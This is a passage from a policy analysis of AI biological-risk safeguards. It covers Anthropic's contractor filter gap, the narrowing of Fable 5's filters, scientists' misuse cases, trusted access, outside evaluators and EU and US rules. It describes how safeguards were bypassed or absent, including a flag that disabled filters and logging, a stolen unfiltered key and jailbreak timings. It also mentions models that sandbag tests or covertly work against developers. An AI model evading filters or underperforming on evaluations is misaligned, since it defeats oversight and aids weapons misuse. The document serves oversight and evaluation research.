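Anthropic objects that nobody can ground calculations of this kind in real statistics. Clymer and colleagues partly agree. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. But too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk has a range of nearly a hundredfold, so a single figure for total harm might mean little. A developer can still set a deadline for repairs without trusting such a figure,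 by basing the deadline on how long it thinks an attack would take. Anthropic and OpenAI have both estimated that an attack would take weeks or months.

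## What happened to the safeguards after release?

A safety case describes how a developer expects its protections to work. During 2026, Anthropic disclosed enough about its operations for outsiders to compare that description with what happened. Its biology filters had not run for one large group of users. It narrowed the filters on Claude Fable 5 two months after launch. It also found scientists using Claude for sensitive work that most of its filters were not meant to stop.

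### Eleven months without filters

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. From then until April 2026, its classifier guards did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. According to The Next Web, which took the details from Anthropic's August risk report, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

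The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging for any traffic that carried it, so the review systems that should have exposed the gap had no record of that traffic. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what people had asked.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the attackers described in CB-1, who have only basic technical training, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. In February, Anthropic assessed the risk from users it had exempted from the filters. The largest group it described was up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company. It had overlooked about five times as many contractors, who had unfiltered access although nobody had decided to give it to them.

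To look for harm, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

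This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided Sonnet 5 missed little. It is much weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because someone hired to ask dangerous questions will leave much the same transcripts whether or not they mean harm. Reading more transcripts might not have helped. The point about short conversations also depends on Anthropic's assumption that an attacker needs weeks of guidance. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems that a single exchange could solve. Anthropic is probably still right that nothing happened, because few people want to make such weapons, and one who did would have had to take a contracting job and discover that the filters were off.

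Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had left out the contractor platforms. More importantly, it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers were not running, rather than a clever jailbreak. He also points to a separate failure in which Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access about 141,000 times during test runs, and nobody noticed until a large retrospective review.

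Claude Opus 4 and its successors had ASL-3 protections for the public throughout this period, but contractors used the same models without the main protection that separates ASL-3 from ASL-2. Thousands of hours of red-teaming could not have revealed this, because red-teamers test how well a filter resists attack, and this filter was not connected for contractors. The gap also undermines the idea that several layers of protection make up for one another's failures, since a single flag disabled both the filter and the monitoring that was supposed to catch what the filter missed. Anthropic could guard against this with fairly little effort by extending its existing test prompts to staff and contractor tools, and by keeping logs on a system that the same flag cannot turn off.

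Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The absence of such disclosures is poor evidence that rivals have no gaps, because Anthropic's first risk report did not mention this failure.

### Narrower filters on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and stricter than ideal, and that it aimed to reduce false alarms later. The August update, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent in the company's tests, was therefore part of the plan. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic simply gave in to the many complaints.

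Anthropic made the change by rewriting the rules for what the classifier blocks. It described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People should now usually get answers about symptoms, test results and biology coursework, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Anthropic classes virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and Fable 5 still routes requests about them to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities.

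To explain why protection remained adequate, Anthropic describes requests as lying along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use work in between. The filter blocks everything past a certain point, which Anthropic sets some way into the harmless region to catch dangerous requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. This safety margin was very wide at launch. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests needs a smaller margin, so Anthropic could narrow it without, in principle, letting anything dangerous through.

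The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how accurate the new classifier is. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate, and readers can't infer one from the 85 percent drop in rerouted queries. If one in every thousand requests the old filter caught was dangerous, and the new one let all of those through, they would account for only 0.1 of the 85 percentage points. For the ASL-3 classifiers in 2025, Anthropic published the share of earlier successful attacks that they blocked. The same kind of figure would have been more useful here than the drop in rerouted queries.

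The August risk report does not settle the matter, because it covers events only up to 15 July, before the update.

### The September misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, found over the previous months, of people using Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. All five involved working scientists or the services that sold them access, as well as ways of getting around the rules against using Claude in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

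| Who used Claude | For what | What the biology filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a resale platform for life scientists, some with military ties | A funding application for research that would make a virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
| A researcher in a credible institution | Planning experiments on an animal virus with pandemic potential | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
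| A customer of another reseller | A complete funding application for research on a family of dangerous viruses | Did not block it, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Designing molecules based on venoms, with a medical aim | Largely let it through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins, mostly presented as medical work | Largely let it through |

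Intent is hard to judge in all of these cases. Research that makes a virus more harmful can help people design vaccines. In the first case, according to the application, the researchers were civilians but the work was at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this discrepancy, even though its filter had blocked the requests. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project or just keeping unpublished work secret. Disguising one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because an honest scientist in a country where Anthropic does not sell Claude would also have to do it to use Claude.

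Scientists may not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic also reports that it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

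Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) welcomes the disclosure as real evidence in a debate full of hypotheticals, and sensibly advises readers neither to dismiss the cases nor to overreact. But it then treats the cases as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The biology cases show only that scientists with possible links to weapons programmes want to use Claude and will break its rules to do so. The essay also finds it encouraging that Anthropic disrupted each case. In the first case, however, the platform's operator was back within days of the ban, and the research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

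The same operator used another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. So Anthropic's filter worked, but the scientists may still have got much of the help they wanted. Developers who argue from marginal risk could cite this as evidence that one company's restrictions achieve little, but it is at least as good an argument for all developers to adopt similar restrictions.

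The second case provides rare evidence of how an earlier decision turned out. Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had left at ASL-2. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, which fits its original judgment that they were too weak to be dangerous. But the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, which suggests the researcher found them useful.

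In the third case, Opus 5 drafted the entire funding application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. This raises a doubt about Fable 5's safeguards, because Opus 5 now answers the dual-use requests that Fable 5's filter catches. Rerouting protects against misuse only to the extent that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at the task, and Anthropic's own tests found the later Mythos 5.1 only modestly better than Opus 5 across biology and chemistry. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) also reports, so they don't show how well the newer filters work.

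### Whom should the safeguards stop?

Anthropic designed its original filters to keep novices from making known weapons. The filters let the toxin and venom research through by design, because it concerned new compounds and its researchers were already experts. A trained scientist with a laboratory has little use for the basic instructions that the filters block most strictly. Such a scientist might want a strong model's help designing and interpreting new experiments, but almost any honest biologist wants that too.

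These cases are little evidence of how often novices try and fail, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones, and a novice whom the filters stopped at the first question would be unlikely to be included. They do suggest that developers must now guard against experts as well as novices, and that the two require different protections. Filters can recognise what a novice would ask for, but a vaccine developer and a weapons scientist may send identical requests, so the useful evidence about experts is who they are and where they work.

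Anthropic goes further and writes that, for specialist work of this kind, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Taken literally, this is too strong, since a classifier can do some of each. But a stricter classifier blocks more beneficial work and a looser one prevents less harm, as users of Fable 5 found. Retraining cannot supply information that is missing from the conversation.

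### Trusted access

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through trusted access, in which the company vets users and gives them a model with fewer restrictions. The same model then has two safeguard levels. The general public uses it with the filters, while vetted users give up some anonymity to get more of its abilities.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model under different restrictions, but permission to use Mythos does not by itself remove the biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs notes that Mythos 5.1 had the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, and that the Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for vetted researchers, was open only by invitation. Life science professionals who pass the vetting get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic is also setting up a programme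 with the US government for people who want to use Mythos-class models in life sciences research and development. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the first participants had joined by late August. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus models.

OpenAI described a comparable scheme in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Approved customers in fields such as biodefence get a less restricted model that will discuss detailed dual-use laboratory work for an agreed purpose, though it still refuses to help with weapons. Before granting access, OpenAI considers the customer's governance, reasons for wanting the model, and biosafety and security standards.

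Vetting an organisation is easier than vetting everyone in it. Under Anthropic's plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories, the company verifies the principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory, who can then add other researchers. This plan doesn't unlock Fable's biology capabilities, but if a biology programme worked the same way, its security would depend on how carefully each principal investigator chose whom to add.

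The bigger problem is that credentials are better evidence of skill than of good intentions. At least one of the scientists in the misuse cases was affiliated with a credible institution, and others had state funding. They would have passed a check that covered only whether they were real biologists. A company also has to look at what the institution does and whom it works for, and a programme like Biopreparat would have had respectable laboratories to show. Trusted access places the fewest restrictions on the people best able to exploit a strong model, so it makes sense only if vetting excludes nearly all of those who would misuse it.

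Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no biology filters running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for weapons and worries more that someone copied its abilities into another model. But Anthropic relied on an outside tip to discover the access, and activity from a stolen vetted account would look like a legitimate researcher's work.

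For that reason, Anthropic wants trusted access to include some data retention so that it can review what vetted users do. The contractor platforms had unfiltered models, weak vetting and no working review, and a planned programme can improve on all three. Retention may be the hardest measure to get customers to accept. Some business customers use Anthropic's models under terms that bar it from keeping records of their conversations, and the resale platform in the first misuse case used such a service to hide its content. A drug company could legitimately want the same terms, because its conversations may contain valuable unpublished research.

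## How can outsiders check a developer's decision?

The public knows about the gap in Anthropic's biology filters only because Anthropic disclosed it. Outsiders can examine only the parts of a decision that the developer shares, and checking some of the five steps behind a safeguard level requires much more access than checking others.

| What outsiders have | What they can check | What they still cannot check |
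|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The wording of the threshold, and whether the determination follows from the reported tests | The details of the threat model, whether the developer left out any tests, and whether the safeguards work |
| The model | The tests, by running their own, and the safeguards, by attacking them | The threat model, and how the developer weighed the results |
| The developer's non-public evidence | The threat model, the tests and the determination | Whether the safeguards run everywhere they should |
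| Staff inside the company | In principle, all five steps | Anything outside the agreed scope |

So far, the evaluators with the deepest access have mostly studied risks other than biological ones. For biological risks, outsiders have relied mainly on published documents and their own tests of the models.

### Published documents

Careful readers can learn a lot from what a developer publishes. Epoch AI used Anthropic's published figures to spot a danger threshold that seemed to require a score of 125 percent. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1, who published as MCNAIR, saw from public evidence that the decision depended on very few experts. But readers can't tell whether a company left out a test with worrying results.

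Poor reporting makes a developer's decision harder to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations. The name stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat behind a test, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to grade a finished system card.

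A system card might report that a model scored 60 percent on a virology test. Readers can't tell whether that score is reassuring or alarming unless they also know how many questions the test had, whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, what specialists scored, and what result would have changed the developer's decision.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the STREAM standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could have improved by copying one another. All three were weak on examples of test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The companies had published before STREAM existed, so these gaps don't show that they ignored it. The gap on elicitation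 is more serious, because developers need good elicitation to rule out a dangerous capability. Companies have a better excuse for withholding examples, some of which could be hazardous, though they could usually write a harmless one in the same style.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks. By 2026, Anthropic was basing its judgments about its strongest models mainly on planning exercises and expert ratings. A developer could therefore now meet every STREAM criterion while explaining its most important evidence badly. Good reporting also can't make a weak test informative, though it does let readers see that the test is weak.

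Some organisations rate whole companies, using public documents and sometimes a questionnaire. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2025), for which a panel of experts grades each developer. In July 2025, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest that month, at 35 and 33 percent, but placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind.

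The two ratings agree on the leaders, which is some evidence that the differences between companies are real. The ratings are much less useful for judging a single decision. A grade combines biology with many other subjects, and a company can earn credit for publishing a good policy that it later applies badly. Companies also write their own answers to the questionnaires.

### Access to the model

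An outsider who can use a model can test it rather than rely on the developer's scores. SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, has since built several more biology tests. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three whose questions SecureBio keeps private. This keeps the questions out of models' training data and away from attackers, but makes them harder for other experts to inspect.

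SecureBio also tests AI agents, which carry out many steps without help. It found them increasingly able to do biosecurity-relevant tasks, both on a computer and in laboratory experiments. In a separate test, agents used AI protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long project. Anthropic later cited a similar weakness when it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. SecureBio's finding gives that argument a little independent support, although it concerns older models. How benchmark scores relate to real-world risk is still an open question, according to Mueller and Donoughe.

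To measure a model's underlying ability, outside testers need a version without safeguards. Unless the weights are public, only the developer can provide one, so independent testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation.

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says that one of the outside tests of GPT-5 assessed how feasible the model's plans for laboratory work were. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release, and that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers may therefore learn only what the company thinks is relevant, unless the testers can also publish their findings themselves.

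Government institutes publish some test results. The US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and its British counterpart (now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology and other subjects before its release in 2024. They reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

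The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a sensitive virology task as people who had only the internet. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but finding them was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

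A fortyfold increase is real progress, and the testers who measured it do not sell the product. But seven hours would not deter a patient attacker with the same skills, and the institute's test can't show whether developers fix jailbreaks quickly enough.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how much safeguards differ between developers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The requests covered many kinds of misuse, so the figures do not measure biological risk. But they help outsiders assess a developer's claim that its model adds little marginal risk over rivals' models, because that claim depends partly on how easily an attacker could use those models.

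Even an excellent test of a finished model misses much of what determines its safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: some of the worst dangers can arise while a company is using a model internally, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers, and its first reason matters less for misuse by the public. The other two apply directly to biology. One procedural question Apollo raises is whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, and Anthropic's did not. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests would also mislead an outside tester as easily as its developer.

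### The developer's private evidence

Some reviewers see the evidence behind a developer's report and can judge its argument. SecureBio has done this for biology, and MCNAIR refers to SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

SecureBio knows the subject as well as anyone, but it also works closely with developers. It licenses its tests to several of them and advised Anthropic on how long an attacker would need help. It has also supplied lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter training data. If SecureBio reviewed a company's biology section, it could therefore have to judge work it had contributed to. A multi-year philanthropic grant and work for the American government and the European Union's AI Office make it less dependent on any one company. Most other reviewers would present the same problem, because few people understand both virology and AI testing, and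 developers want to hire or consult nearly all of them.

METR's reviews of another section of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reviewer can achieve. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

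Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Its earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are often badly calibrated. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, which Anthropic's argument did not account for.

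METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. A reviewer in biology could not rely much on a similar lack of public reports, because someone using a model to make a weapon would try to hide it, whereas many people would be eager to announce that a model had automated their research.

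METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on non-public material from an earlier review. METR says this included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report. METR tries to indicate where such material affected its conclusions. Readers know that someone outside Anthropic has inspected this evidence, although they can't inspect it themselves.

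To assess Anthropic's CB-2 judgments, a reviewer with this access could check whether the experts' ratings matched their written comments, whether the system card left out any trials, and whether the internal threat model supports the assumption that a novice would need weeks of help. Readers of the published documents have to take all of this on trust.

Reviewers and developers usually exchange drafts. METR (2025) reported that this led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's own review. Such revisions make the final texts more accurate, but they can also hide how weak the first version was. In 2026, METR addressed this problem by publishing its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix describing the differences, and advising readers to use the original.

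These reviews often appear too late to affect a release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By 5 November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and was days from releasing Mythos 5.2. A late review can still improve the next report, and a company may be more careful if it expects to be reviewed.

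Most reviews cover one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That review covered the risk of models acting against their developers. A similar review of biological risk would be especially valuable, because one reviewer could apply the same tests and baseline to every company's models.

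### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

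METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

The first major assessment from METR's work inside Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

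SecureBio, a more relevant evaluator for biology than METR, also works with Anthropic, as does the consultancy Accenture. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. The strongest outside scrutiny currently goes to risks other than biology, even though the company's safeguard levels exist largely because of biological risk.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's access provides no meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

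METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. It has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed a threshold. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to do either, although METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily, and it would have the strongest reason to end METR's access during a serious dispute, when that access would be most valuable.

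OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. None of their announced assignments covers biology:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
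| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, followed by a planned test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI describes the evaluators' initial focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That focus therefore excludes the filters that stop the public from getting biological help.

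Transluce's terms at OpenAI are also stricter than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

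OpenAI can also ask outside assessors to delay publishing their findings. One of its principles for assessors is that developers should have time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

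Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

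The criticism is fair, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's promise, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI did it voluntarily. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Embedded evaluators could answer several open questions about biological safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims from a developer and try to verify or falsify them. Suitable claims in biology could be that classifier guards run on every route to the model and that staff fix serious jailbreaks within a stated number of days. Evaluators could check the first against the company's traffic records and the second against its repair logs, without needing to see dangerous biological information.

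Checking a developer's capability claims would take expertise in the subject being tested. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team that specialises in deceptive models could confirm that Anthropic ran a virology trial as described, but it would need virologists to judge whether the model's advice was good.

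### Secrecy and verification

Developers withhold information mainly because some details could help an attacker and others could help a competitor. Anthropic gives both reasons for sharing evidence with evaluators instead of the public.

When the danger comes from attackers, information that helps outsiders check a developer's decision can also help those attackers. A detailed threat model identifies the steps at which an attacker most needs help, and examples of requests that got through a filter show its limits. An outsider would want both to judge whether the developer had tested the right abilities and blocked the right requests.

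Developers could fill many of the gaps in their published reports without helping attackers. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing what an error band means or how many experts were on a panel. Repair times are harder to publish safely, because an attacker could use them to estimate how long a new jailbreak might last. A company could still publish a broad range, or have an outsider confirm that repairs met a deadline.

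Commercial secrecy can hide just as much from outsiders. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

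A developer can have good reason to redact a report. In 2025, METR concluded that the cuts to an earlier Anthropic report were justified on balance. METR (2026) then compared the public text of a similar report on Opus 4.6 with the original and assessed the redactions against four criteria. This is a practical compromise because the company keeps sensitive material confidential while someone else judges whether the redactions are justified. Readers also learn whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion.

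Another compromise is to give the full findings to a small group with the power to act on them. OpenAI's board committee for safety and security, for example, will receive Transluce's unredacted report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that developers already share many details of their evaluations privately with government institutes. It also argues that public reporting would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. A board committee can question executives in a way the public can't, but it belongs to the developer under review. A government institute is more independent and may know more about real attackers.

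Delaying publication works well for a flaw that the developer can fix. Computer security researchers have long given companies time to fix a weakness before publishing it, usually with a deadline so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely. A delay is less useful for a threat model, because an account of what an attacker lacks may stay dangerous for years. Confidential review is probably the best option for that kind of evidence.

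When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewer, so people need to consider the reviewer's funding, ties and working conditions when judging the review. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A biology reviewer could do the same without disclosing anything about biology.

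## Which laws and standards govern safeguard levels and their audit?

No law in the European Union or the United States specifies which safeguards a model must have once it reaches a given level of biological ability. Developers set their own safeguard levels, and the laws mostly require them to write those levels down, report them and keep to them. Only the European Commission has clear power to demand further safeguards for a particular model.

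A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own policy, and an adequacy audit checks whether that policy is good enough. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed CB-2 and released it with ASL-3 protections, the company would pass a compliance audit, because its policy promises little more for such a model. It might well fail an adequacy audit, because it recommends stronger protections to the industry. A company can also have a good policy and not follow it, as when Anthropic's filters did not run for its contractors.

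| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who checks compliance with the developer's policy | Who checks whether the policy is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, model by model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, at least once a year | The developer, with outside tests of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The state attorney general | Nobody |
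| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | State regulators and the attorney general | Nobody, unless regulators add rules |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Assessors, on terms the companies largely set | The companies |

### The European Union's Act and Code

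Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test those models, evaluate and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the Act as the first attempt anywhere to manage systemic risks from such models through a binding framework while leaving room for innovation. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

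The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. At least one tier must lie above the model's current abilities. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far.

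CB-2 fits these rules imperfectly. Anthropic's models have not reached this tier, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had, so it is doubtful that CB-2 is measurable in the sense the Code intends. Anthropic could define a more precise tier in the documents it gives to the AI Office.

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. Such a margin matters for results like Claude Sonnet 3.7's planning trial, in which the measurement error was larger than the distance to the limit. But the developer decides how wide the margin should be and how much risk is acceptable.

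The developer explains these decisions to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it normally submits by the day of release. The report must justify why the developer considers the risk acceptable and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Mowshowitz wanted something close to this when he complained that Anthropic had not said which result would put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. The AI Office may have an answer that the public lacks, because it receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

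### Outside testing under the Code

Developers must also have the model tested by independent evaluators, and the Code excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially. The evaluators need adequate time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 working days in most cases, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This requirement would largely address the criticism from reviewers who found no independent biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release. However, the lack of a published assessment doesn't prove a breach, because the evaluators' findings may be in the confidential report.

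A developer can skip outside testing in two situations. The first is when it searched early but found no qualified evaluators, which could easily happen in biology, where they are scarce. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In that case, the new model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk.

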